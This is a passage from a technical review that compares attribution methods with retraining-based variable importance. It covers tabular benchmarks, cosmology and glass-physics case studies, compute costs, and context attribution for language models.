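| Model | Excess error, products | Marginal, nonlinear | LOCO, linear | LOCO, products | Shapley, products |
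|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.217 | 0.942 | 0.977 | 0.819 | 0.956 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.985 | 0.815 | 0.948 |
| XGBoost | 0.550 | 0.774 | 0.939 | 0.789 | 0.889 |
| LightGBM | 0.524 | 0.830 | 0.954 | 0.805 | 0.923 |
| CatBoost | 0.401 | 0.845 | 0.950 | 0.829 | 0.953 |
| Elastic net | 0.808 | 0.549 | 0.995 | 0.365 | 0.362 |

How well these methods identify important inputs depends heavily on the model. Elastic net was the best at identifying them when the relationship was linear. When the outcome depended on products of inputs, which elastic net cannot represent, its LOCO and Shapley scores did about as well as a random ranking.

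The model that predicted best did not always find the important inputs best. CatBoost's excess error on products was nearly twice TabPFN-3's, yet its LOCO scores identified slightly more of the important inputs. With 1,000 observations, 50 inputs and a correlation of 0.9, the LOCO scores for products were right for about 67% of the inputs with TabPFN-3 and 57% with TabICLv2, compared with an average of 75% for the tree methods.

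The foundation models' clearest advantage was in marginal importance, but some of it may come from the procedure, because the researchers tuned each of the other models only once, on all the inputs. A tree method with settings chosen for 50 inputs can badly overfit when it receives only one. For products, where every marginal importance is zero, the absolute values of XGBoost's estimates added up to 6.5 times the outcome's variance on average, compared with 0.07 for TabPFN-3. Retuning the tree methods for each input might have narrowed the gap.

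The Shapley results also come from easier conditions than the LOCO results. The researchers calculated them only for tables with 10 inputs, and filled in missing inputs using the exact formula that had generated the data. An analyst with real data would have to estimate how the inputs depend on each other. All the simulated inputs were normally distributed, so the methods were not tested on categories, missing values or the more complicated dependence that real tables often contain.

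## What have scientists learned from each approach?

Physical scientists often use networks mainly as instruments for studying the system that produced the data. Cosmology is a good field for comparing the two approaches because cosmologists can simulate thousands of universes with known properties. They can train a network to estimate those properties from a map, score each pixel's importance to the estimates, then remove part of the map and train again.

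Gravity has gathered the matter in the universe into a *cosmic web* of dense clumps (halos) and long filaments, with nearly empty voids in between. Two numbers describe much of its structure: $\Omega_m$, the density of matter relative to a standard reference density, and $\sigma_8$, a measure of how unevenly the matter is spread. Cosmologists usually estimate them from summary statistics, such as the strength of density variations at each scale. A neural network can instead use every pixel of a map, and several groups have tried to find out which parts of the web the network's estimates depend on.

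### Peaks or voids in weak-lensing maps?

Matter between the Earth and a distant galaxy bends the galaxy's light and slightly distorts its image, an effect called *weak lensing*. By measuring the distortion of many galaxies, astronomers can map the *convergence*, which is positive where there is more matter than average along the line of sight and negative where there is less. In *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*, Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020) studied a network that estimates $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ from simulated convergence maps. They first showed that adding the network's estimates to five standard statistics shrank the region of plausible values by about 20%, so the network was using information that those statistics miss.

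They then applied seven attribution methods, which gave conflicting results. Some highlighted the dense peaks, and others highlighted the regions around the lowest points. To choose between the methods, the researchers used the random-weights check described in the previous section.

| Method | Where the high scores fell | Rank correlation with the random network's map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Around low points | −0.001 |
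| Gradient times input | Around low points | 0.000 |
| LRP-ε | Around low points | −0.004 |
| Guided Backprop | Dense regions | −0.025 |
| LRP-αβ | Dense regions | 0.173 |
| Deconvolution | Partly a checkerboard pattern | −0.675 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | Dense regions | 0.989 |

An astronomer who used only deep Taylor decomposition would have concluded that the network relies on peaks, but a random network produces almost the same map. Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues kept gradients and gradient times input, the only methods whose maps from the trained and random networks had no statistically significant correlation on any of three measures. Excluding LRP-ε by this rule was harsh, because this version of layer-wise relevance propagation becomes identical to gradient times input when its constant ε is zero. Each map also has more than 260,000 pixels, so even a correlation of −0.004 can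 be statistically significant.

The researchers compared regions by adding up the squared scores, since squaring keeps positive and negative scores from canceling. They did this for networks trained on clean maps and on maps with *shape noise*, which arises because galaxies have different shapes even without lensing.

| Share of the total squared score | Gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
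| Clean maps, negative convergence | 86% | 83% |
| Noisy maps, negative convergence | 13% | 2% |
| Noisy maps, convergence above three standard deviations | 36% | 68% |

(The paper's abstract gives 69% as the lower figure for clean maps, but its results and conclusions both give 83%.)

On clean maps, the network was most sensitive to regions with less matter than average. Noise hid the detail in those regions, and the network trained on noisy maps responded mainly to dense regions. The researchers inferred that low-density regions could become much more useful to cosmologists if surveys can reduce the noise. Training on maps with one region removed at a time would not have revealed this pattern of sensitivity in a network that receives the whole map.

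But the percentages are shares of squared sensitivity or contribution, not of information. If two pixels have the same slope and the second has four times the convergence, gradient times input gives the second pixel 16 times the squared score. This helps explain why the densest regions' share was 36% with one method and 68% with the other. Neither figure shows how well a network could estimate $\Omega_m$ from those regions alone. To measure that, the researchers would have had to remove the rest of each map and retrain the network.

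### Maps of the first galaxies

Hydrogen gas emits and absorbs radio waves with a wavelength of 21 cm. The expansion of the universe stretches the waves on their way to Earth, and the amount of stretching, or *redshift*, indicates when they were emitted. Radio astronomers plan to use this signal to map how the first galaxies heated and then ionized the gas around them.

In *Machine learning astrophysics from 21 cm lightcones*, Prelogović, Mesinger and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 10,000 simulations of this period to estimate four properties of early galaxies. They used averaged gradient maps to check that what a network had learned was physically reasonable. Its estimate of how efficiently galaxies ionize gas was most sensitive to the era when the gas was being ionized. Its estimates of two X-ray properties were most sensitive to the earlier era of heating. The fourth property, the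 smallest halo that can form stars, affects the whole history, and the gradients for its estimate were large throughout.

The researchers warned against reading the maps quantitatively, because a gradient describes the effect of changing each pixel independently. In a real universe, more efficient ionization would change many pixels together. If two neighbouring pixels have slopes of 5 and −5, both look important on the map, but brightening them by the same amount leaves the estimate unchanged.

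Gradient maps can still help researchers choose which inputs to investigate. In *Removing Astrophysics in 21 cm maps with Neural Networks*, Villanueva-Domingo and Villaescusa-Navarro (2020) used a neural network to estimate three properties of early galaxies from maps at a single redshift. At redshift 15, the largest gradients were relatively far from the densest regions, where the sources of radiation are. At redshift 10, a later time, many of them were in heated and ionized regions or along their edges. The researchers had expected the network to depend on the sources, and they cautioned that firmer conclusions needed more work. The gradient maps for the three properties were also very similar at redshift 15. They took this to mean that the network used the same pixels for each property, but the maps could also be similar because the three estimates share almost all of the network's layers.

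They also compared the information a network retains with the information in its data. Their main network turned a 21 cm map into a map of the underlying matter. They froze its first half and trained a smaller network to estimate the properties of galaxies from that half's output. The estimates had an $R^2$ of 0.76 ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average). Retraining the first half as well raised the $R^2$ to 0.89. So the maps contained information about galaxies that the frozen half had not passed on in a usable form, and no attribution map of the frozen network could have shown how much.

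Prelogović and colleagues also retrained their networks on degraded maps, because real radio maps will contain noise and contamination. In one version of the data, they added the noise expected from 1,000 hours of observation with the Square Kilometre Array, a planned radio telescope. In another, they also removed every spatial pattern likely to be contaminated by nearer radio sources. For their best network, noise lowered $R^2$ by only a few per cent. Removing the patterns as well lowered it much further, to 0.80 for the efficiency of ionization and to 0.53 for the minimum energy of the X-rays that escape a galaxy. Each removed pattern is spread over the whole map, so scoring single pixels could not have measured how much the patterns mattered.

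The noise probably removed less information than the drop in accuracy suggests. The three network designs performed differently on clean maps but about equally on contaminated ones, and the researchers suspected that the dataset was now limiting accuracy. When they trained on each simulation with one, two and then ten samples of noise, the error on new maps kept falling. A larger collection of simulations might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

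### Attribution and retraining on the same maps

Lahiry and colleagues used both approaches on the same problem. Their maps came from simulations that include gravity, gas, exploding stars and black holes. The last three are hard to model, so cosmologists want to know whether they can discard the parts of a map that these affect most.

For $\Omega_m$, Integrated Gradients gave the highest scores to the deepest voids and the dense clusters. Thick filaments scored fairly high and thin ones low. The pattern for $\sigma_8$ was similar, with slightly higher scores in dense regions than in voids. The attribution maps could not show whether voids and clusters provide different information or the same information.

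The researchers then removed information from the maps and retrained the model on what remained. They first filtered out all structure below a certain size. Accuracy rose steeply as they allowed finer detail, then levelled off well before the finest detail in the maps. Cosmologists could therefore discard the smallest scales, where gas and exploding stars have their strongest effects, and lose little accuracy. Integrated Gradients could not have supported this advice, because it scores individual pixels, and each pixel contains both large and small structures.

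Next they removed pixels according to density, replacing each with a random value from the full range of densities in the dataset, and trained a new network for every threshold.

| Pixels replaced with noise | Accuracy of the retrained network |
|---|---|
| Density below twice the average | $R^2$ lower by about 10% |
| Density below five times the average | $R^2$ of about 0.8 for $\Omega_m$ and 0.6 for $\sigma_8$ |
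| Density above half the average | Almost no loss |
| Density above a quarter of the average | $R^2$ lower by about 10% |

Voids are roughly the regions below half the average density, so a network could do almost as well with only the voids intact, and also with all the voids removed. This suggests that dense and empty regions carry much of the same information, like the strongly correlated inputs described earlier. But retraining alone would not have shown that a network given the whole map responds to both kinds of region.

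Voids also cover far more of the map than halos do. When Lahiry and colleagues compared networks by the number of intact pixels instead of the density threshold, dense regions provided at least as much information per pixel as voids, and clearly more about $\sigma_8$.

The claim that voids are nearly sufficient needs some caution, because the noise reveals where the removed regions were. A halo replaced with random values is still a small noisy patch in a smooth void, and the retrained network can use its position. The researchers acknowledged this, and noted that a network might also recognise a void from the outline of the noise that replaced it. The cuts therefore destroyed the internal structure of halos but left much of the information about where they were. (ROAR has the same weakness.)

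As a control, the researchers replaced the same number of pixels at random. The retrained networks did worse than those trained with the least dense pixels replaced, so the number of lost pixels could not explain the results. Song and colleagues found the reverse in photographs of birds, where scattered gaps did much less damage than a single large one. The difference may come from how the gaps were filled. A network can learn to ignore a fixed colour, but a scattered pixel with a plausible random density looks much like a real one.

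The attribution maps helped explain the retraining result by showing which part of the cosmic web the networks had stopped using, something the accuracy figures alone would not have shown. Lahiry and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the networks trained on randomly damaged maps and found high scores in the voids but no longer in the filaments and halos. The random damage had apparently broken up the fine structures but left the broad empty regions recognisable.

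The researchers also trained networks on gravity-only simulations, which leave out gas, stars and black holes. Networks trained and tested on the full simulations estimated $\Omega_m$ just as well as networks trained and tested on gravity-only maps, and $\sigma_8$ only slightly worse. But when the researchers tested a gravity-only network on the full simulations, $R^2$ for $\sigma_8$ fell close to zero. Exploding stars and black holes smooth out small clumps of matter, and a network that never trained on this effect estimates $\sigma_8$ too low. The full maps still contain almost all the information about $\sigma_8$, but an astronomer who saw only the gravity-only network's results on them might have concluded that it was gone.

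The simulated maps had no observational noise. The weak-lensing results suggest that noise does more harm in low-density regions, so voids may be less useful in real surveys.

### Where will a glass give way?

The particles in a glass are packed without a regular pattern. When the glass is slowly deformed, it resists for a while, and then a small group of particles suddenly rearranges. Physicists have long tried to find out what distinguishes the places where this is about to happen. Murphy and Bassett studied this question with the Distributed Information Bottleneck, which trains a model with adjustable noise on each input.

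The data came from two-dimensional simulations of glasses made of small and large particles. Some of the glasses had cooled slowly and others quickly. The model predicted whether a given neighbourhood was about to rearrange. Its 100 inputs were the densities of small or large particles in rings at different distances from the centre.

| Information about the 100 densities | Accuracy, slowly cooled glass | Accuracy, quickly cooled glass |
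|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 71.8% | 69.5% |
| 20 bits | 91.3% | 85.4% |

At about 20 bits, the model was roughly as accurate as a support vector machine, a linear model that received all 100 densities in full. Such a linear model learns a weighted sum of the densities, which physicists call *softness* and use to measure how prone a region is to rearrange.

The first bits came mainly from the rings nearest the centre that usually contain few particles. In the slowly cooled glass, the most useful single bit combined partial information, mostly from two of these rings, one for the small particles and one for the large. For each ring, the model in effect used only whether the density was above or below a threshold. The threshold was the density that best separated neighbourhoods that were about to rearrange from those that were not.

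When allowed more bits of information, the model added rings farther out, often at distances where small particles are common or large ones rare. It used more distant rings in the slowly cooled glass, whose structure is more regular. When allowed 20 bits for the quickly cooled glass, the model used one ring to count the small particles in the first dense layer around the centre.

The weights of a support vector machine or the gradients of a network would score each ring, but they would not show that a rough threshold on a few rings is enough for about 70% accuracy. They would also assign weight to rings that carry largely the same information. The bottleneck is a new model, so it could not be used to explain why an existing softness measure had flagged a particular neighbourhood.

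Densities in rings leave out direction, so the first experiment could not test whether direction matters. Murphy and Bassett therefore repeated the analysis on the quickly cooled glass with the position of every particle as input. One encoder compressed the positions of the small particles and another those of the large ones, and nothing in the design favoured distance over direction. With 66 bits in total, most of the information the model used still came from particles at the same few distances near the centre, and almost none of it was about their direction.

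That result supports describing the glass by ring densities. It applies only at this limit on bits, since a model allowed more might have used direction. A gradient map of one neighbourhood could show that a network responds to a particle's direction, but not whether a new model trained without that information would predict any worse.

### Varying physical properties instead of pixels

Some questions about a fixed network concern properties that no single pixel represents. In *strong lensing*, a massive galaxy bends the light of another galaxy behind it into arcs or a ring. Fewer than one galaxy in 1,000 acts as such a lens, and astronomers use neural networks to search sky surveys for these lenses. To draw conclusions from the ones they find, astronomers need to know which kinds the networks tend to miss.

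In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) first used Grad-CAM. Its maps correctly highlighted the central galaxy and the ring around it, but did not show which lenses the network would miss. They then introduced a *sensitivity probe*, which keeps the network's weights fixed. The probe groups test images by a physical property, or alters the property in steps, and records the network's average confidence in the correct answer at each value.

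They applied the probe to two networks that had already found more than 500 promising lens candidates in the Dark Energy Survey. Both networks were trained on about 150,000 simulated lenses. Network A's non-lens examples were all elliptical galaxies, while Network B's included all kinds of objects.

- **Colour.** The researchers multiplied the brightness in each of three colour bands by a random factor. When these factors typically varied by 50%, accuracy on an even mix of lenses and other objects fell from nearly 100% to about 75%.
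- **Sharpness.** Telescopes and the atmosphere blur every image slightly. Both networks did worse when the simulated images were more blurred than those used in training, and also when they were sharper.
- **Size of the ring.** This made little difference to either network.
- **Brightness.** Network A became noticeably less reliable when the background galaxy was faint or the foreground galaxy very bright. Network B had no trouble with bright foreground galaxies.

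The sharpness result led the researchers to conclude that their search had probably missed several lenses, because the survey images were sharper than the training simulations. The blur was about 0.8 arcseconds in the survey images and about 1 arcsecond in the simulations. The researchers recommended training on a wider range of blur.

Sharper images contain more information, so retraining on them should improve accuracy. A retraining study would therefore not have revealed the fault in the existing networks. A saliency map would probably not have revealed it either, because blur affects the whole image and the network could still respond to the ring in the right place.

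Distribution shift is usually a nuisance when researchers alter the inputs of a fixed model, but Jacobs and colleagues wanted to measure its effects. They acknowledged that their random colour changes do not correspond to any real population of galaxies, so the test shows that the networks depend on colour but not how many unusually coloured lenses the networks have missed. This method also cannot distinguish a bad network from a hard image. A faint background galaxy may be difficult for any network to detect, and the researchers would have to train another network with more faint examples to find out how much better one could do.

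## What does each method cost to run?

Post hoc methods run an existing model several times for each prediction they explain. Retraining methods need whole training runs, but one set of runs covers an entire dataset. A forward pass computes a model's output for one example, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much work. Training does both for every example, usually many times.

### Counting passes and training runs

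The table gives the computation each method needs for $p$ input components, then for tabular data with 20 columns and for an image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total), a common size for image classifiers. The settings for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are those Hooker and colleagues used in ROAR.

| Method | Work | 20 columns | 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity map | Backward passes per example | 1 | 1 |
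| SmoothGrad, 15 copies | Backward passes per example | 15 | 15 |
| Integrated Gradients, 25 points | Backward passes per example | 25 | 25 |
| Occlusion | $p + 1$ forward passes per example | 21 | 50,177 |
| Permutation importance | $p + 1$ passes over the test set | 21 | 50,177 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^p$ evaluations per example | 1,048,576 | About $10^{15{,}104}$ |
| LOCO | $p$ further training runs | 20 | 50,176 |
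| Distributed Information Bottleneck | One training run with a sweep of $\beta$ | 1 run, 20 encoders | 1 run, 50,176 encoders |
| Random-mask training, used for LOCO | One training run, then $p + 1$ passes over the test set | 1 run, 21 passes | 1 run, 50,177 passes |

The compute a gradient method needs does not depend on $p$, because one backward pass gives the slope for every component. Exact Shapley values take too much compute for an image, so programs estimate them by sampling. The Distributed Information Bottleneck needs a single run, but that run can still take a lot of compute because each training step runs an encoder for every component.

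Grouping pixels makes the other methods more practical. The same image contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so occlusion would take 197 forward passes and LOCO 196 training runs. LOCO would still require a lot of training, since ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and a single run that goes through them 90 times makes 115 million forward passes and as many backward passes. The compute for one such run could produce about 115 million sensitivity maps, or pixel-by-pixel occlusion maps for roughly 7,000 images.

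For small tables, the difference hardly matters. LOCO on the bicycle data requires 12 more models, which an ordinary computer can train quickly.

### The bills for two experiments

Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets for ROAR and trained five networks on each alteration. The 540 seems to count training and test sets separately, because 18 rankings, five levels of removal and three photo collections give 270 alterations. On that reading, the total is 1,350 training runs; it would be 2,700 if each of the 540 datasets had needed its own five networks. Unlike LOCO, ROAR doesn't need more training runs when images have more pixels, because it removes a share of the pixels at once.

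ROAR also needs an attribution map for every training image, as Cai and colleagues pointed out, whereas a test on a fixed model needs maps only for test images. Some of the rankings came from applying Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad's 15 noisy copies of each image, which takes 375 gradient calculations per image. That comes to 480 million for ImageNet, about four times as many as in the training run above.

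O'Connor and Andreas used roughly 100 training runs, including initial exploration, to study scrambled text. Each new question about the context, such as whether adjectives matter, required training at least one more model. Testing the same question on a fixed model takes one pass through the test text.

### Cheaper ways to refit a model

A model without temperature readings probably has much in common with the original model, so training it from scratch repeats a lot of work. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, replaced retraining with a single regression. Their method, LazyVI, first sets component $j$ to its average in every training example, which gives the altered inputs $X_i^{(j)}$. It then looks for the small change $\omega$ in the network's parameters $\theta$ that best corrects the resulting errors:

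$$\min_{\omega}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[Y_i - h_\theta(X_i^{(j)}) - \omega^\top \nabla_\theta h_\theta(X_i^{(j)})\Big]^2 + \lambda \lVert\omega\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the original network and $\nabla_\theta h_\theta$ is its gradient with respect to the parameters. The formula treats the output as a linear function of the parameters near their original values. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the change small.

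In the earlier example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the original model predicts $x_1 + x_2$. Setting $x_1$ to its average of zero leaves a prediction of $x_2$ and raises the squared error by 1. LazyVI then regresses the remaining error on $x_2$. With no penalty, it adds $0.9x_2$ to the prediction, which gives the retrained model and its LOCO score of 0.19. With $\lambda = 1$, it would add only $0.45x_2$, and the score would be 0.39. Too strong a penalty therefore leaves the score between those of the fixed and retrained models. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-out data.

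In a simulation with four inputs and 1,000 examples, LazyVI took 0.6 seconds and retraining took 7.5, with similar accuracy. LazyVI saved less time when the task was to predict winter rainfall from 220 sea surface temperatures, with groups of them removed (1.8 seconds against 3.2). Another test used ten climate indices, several of which measure El Niño and are nearly identical. Replacing an index with its average without changing the network greatly overestimated the importance of two El Niño indices, while LazyVI's estimates were much closer to those from retraining.

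LazyVI needs the training data and the network's internals. Its guarantees require a wide network that starts close to the retrained one. When Gao and colleagues applied the linear formula around random parameters instead of trained ones, the estimates were much less accurate.

*Warm starting* also starts from the original parameters but drops the linear formula. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) describes a version that continues ordinary training with the component set to a constant, then stops early to save time and avoid overfitting. Gao and colleagues tried a single training step of this kind on handwritten digits with randomly deleted pixels, and it matched full retraining almost exactly while running five times faster. But stopping too soon leaves the reduced model badly trained, which inflates the component's score.

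Cai and colleagues reported a 100-fold training speed-up over keep-and-retrain for the strictest version of keep-and-fine-tune, which updates only the network's final layer. The speed-up comes from using 10% of the training images for 10% of the usual number of passes, and does not by itself show that the results are equally good. The smaller training set also needs fewer attribution maps. However, the hidden layers cannot adapt to the altered images.

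### Models that accept new columns without training

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN don't need refitting. The developers train TabPFN once, on about 10 million artificial datasets according to *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024). It then predicts on any new dataset in a single forward pass, as *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) describes, and a table with one column deleted is just another new dataset.

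There are also no settings to tune for each reduced table, which removes one source of error in LOCO. But each forward pass has to process the whole table, and the number of subsets for exact Shapley values still doubles with every added column. Dataset size is another limit, since the developers' claim to outperform all earlier methods, which the review *TabPFN* (2025) quotes, covers only datasets of up to 10,000 samples. The scores also describe only what this pretrained model can extract from the columns.

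### Deleting parts of a prompt

Retraining a large language model for each question about its input is infeasible, so researchers instead delete parts of a prompt and measure how much less likely the model's original response becomes. This method, called *context attribution*, is occlusion applied to text, so it measures a passage's contribution to one response rather than its predictive value.

For a prompt with 100 sentences, exact scores take 101 forward passes, one with the full prompt and one without each sentence. The last 100 passes process 99 sentences each, or 9,900 in total. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combined several ways to reduce this:

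- **Caching.** A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting sentence 60 does not change its calculations for the first 59. Storing those calculations saves about half the work and leaves the scores the same.
- **Deleting paragraphs first.** Suppose the prompt has ten paragraphs of ten sentences. The program deletes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two with the highest scores, and tests only their 20 sentences. It processes $10 \times 90 + 20 \times 19 = 1{,}280$ sentences, almost eight times fewer.
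- **Using a smaller model.** The large model writes the response, and a smaller model from the same family estimates how likely that response is after each deletion. With 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, each pass takes about a ninth of the work.

Together, these shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster, and scoring a response took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. The researchers tested them on questions with supporting documents, where a few passages usually determine the answer. They checked whether the shortcuts found the passages with unusually high exact scores. The result may not hold for summaries that draw a little from every paragraph.

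*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which does most of its computation in a preliminary stage. Attention weights take little extra computation because the model already produces them, but averaging them gives unreliable scores. AT2 learns how much to count each attention head by predicting the effects of random deletions. This training used 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then took less than half the time of one forward pass, compared with at least 32 passes for methods that fit a new linear model to deletions from each prompt. By this count, AT2 requires less total computation after about 2,000 responses. It performed about as well as the linear-model methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it requires access to the model's attention weights or hidden states.

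Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of evaluations need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm estimates the effect of deleting each token by treating deletion as gradual and combining gradients with higher derivatives in random directions. To keep errors near $\varepsilon$, it needs a number of evaluations proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.01 this is about 215, ignoring a constant factor, whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass. The guarantee also depends on the higher derivatives shrinking quickly, which the researchers checked only on a model with 1 billion parameters.

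A low score is still hard to interpret, even when it is faster to calculate. A model may have learned the capital of France in training, so deleting a sentence that states it changes nothing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts AttriBoT's scores to distinguish what the model takes from the prompt from what it learned in training. For a prompt with $k$ passages, its rule attributes a passage's content to the model's own knowledge when the passage has less than $1/k$ of the total positive score. But a passage can also score low because it is irrelevant or because another passage repeats it. The rule also credits at least one passage whenever any score is positive, however small the effect.

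### Small models as stand-ins

Deletion methods can be expensive even without a long prompt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, calculated that LIME explanations for 50 examples, with 1,000 queries each, would cost more than $100 on GPT-4o. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP on small open models instead. Before using a small model, they compared its explanations with the large model's on up to 50 examples from the same task, and then used it only for inputs on which both models gave the same answer. The small models' explanations were over 90% as faithful to the large model as the large model's own explanations, and cost 88.2% less. With GPT-4o as the large model and the small models running locally, LIME was about 14 times cheaper for judging the tone of sentences but less than 6 times cheaper for multiple-choice questions.

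Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. A small model may reach the right answer from a keyword while the large one uses the whole sentence, so the sample comparison is the more important check.

Retraining experiments can also use small models in place of large ones. O'Connor and Andreas could train so many models because each was small. It is uncertain whether such results hold for larger models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) finds that small models usually respond to changes in training data much as large ones do, but that this may not hold when the small model is very small. That study changed which data the models were trained on, rather than deleting parts of each input, so it supports the approach only indirectly.

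Fine-tuning a pretrained language model on degraded inputs is another compromise. The SNLI experiments described earlier fine-tuned BERT for each alteration, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. But BERT had already learned from intact text, so good results after fine-tuning on shuffled sentences may be partly due to what it had already learned about likely word orders.

### Access to weights and data

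An analyst may have enough computing power but lack access to the model's weights or output probabilities. Occlusion, unlike gradient methods, doesn't need the weights, but for a language model it works best with the probability of the original response. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random deletions, needs these probabilities, so the researchers had to run it on their own computers. When a service returns only text, an analyst can score how similar each new answer is to the original, but this measures a change in wording or meaning rather than in probability.

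Retraining methods such as LOCO require data but not access to the original model. A hospital can calculate LOCO scores from its own patient records without seeing a vendor's model. An outside auditor with access to the model but not the records can use occlusion but not LOCO. LazyVI requires both the model and the records.

### Paying for repeated runs

A gradient map is the same every time for a given network and image. SmoothGrad, LIME and sampled Shapley values vary with the random samples, and halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples. Retraining results also vary randomly, and reducing that variation takes more training runs.

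If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of $m$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. For ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed at random, Hooker and colleagues gave a margin of ±0.13 percentage points. If that is the standard deviation, one run of each model is enough to detect a difference of one percentage point at two standard errors, but detecting 0.1 points takes 14 runs of each. Redundant inputs have small LOCO scores, so measuring them by retraining takes the most runs.
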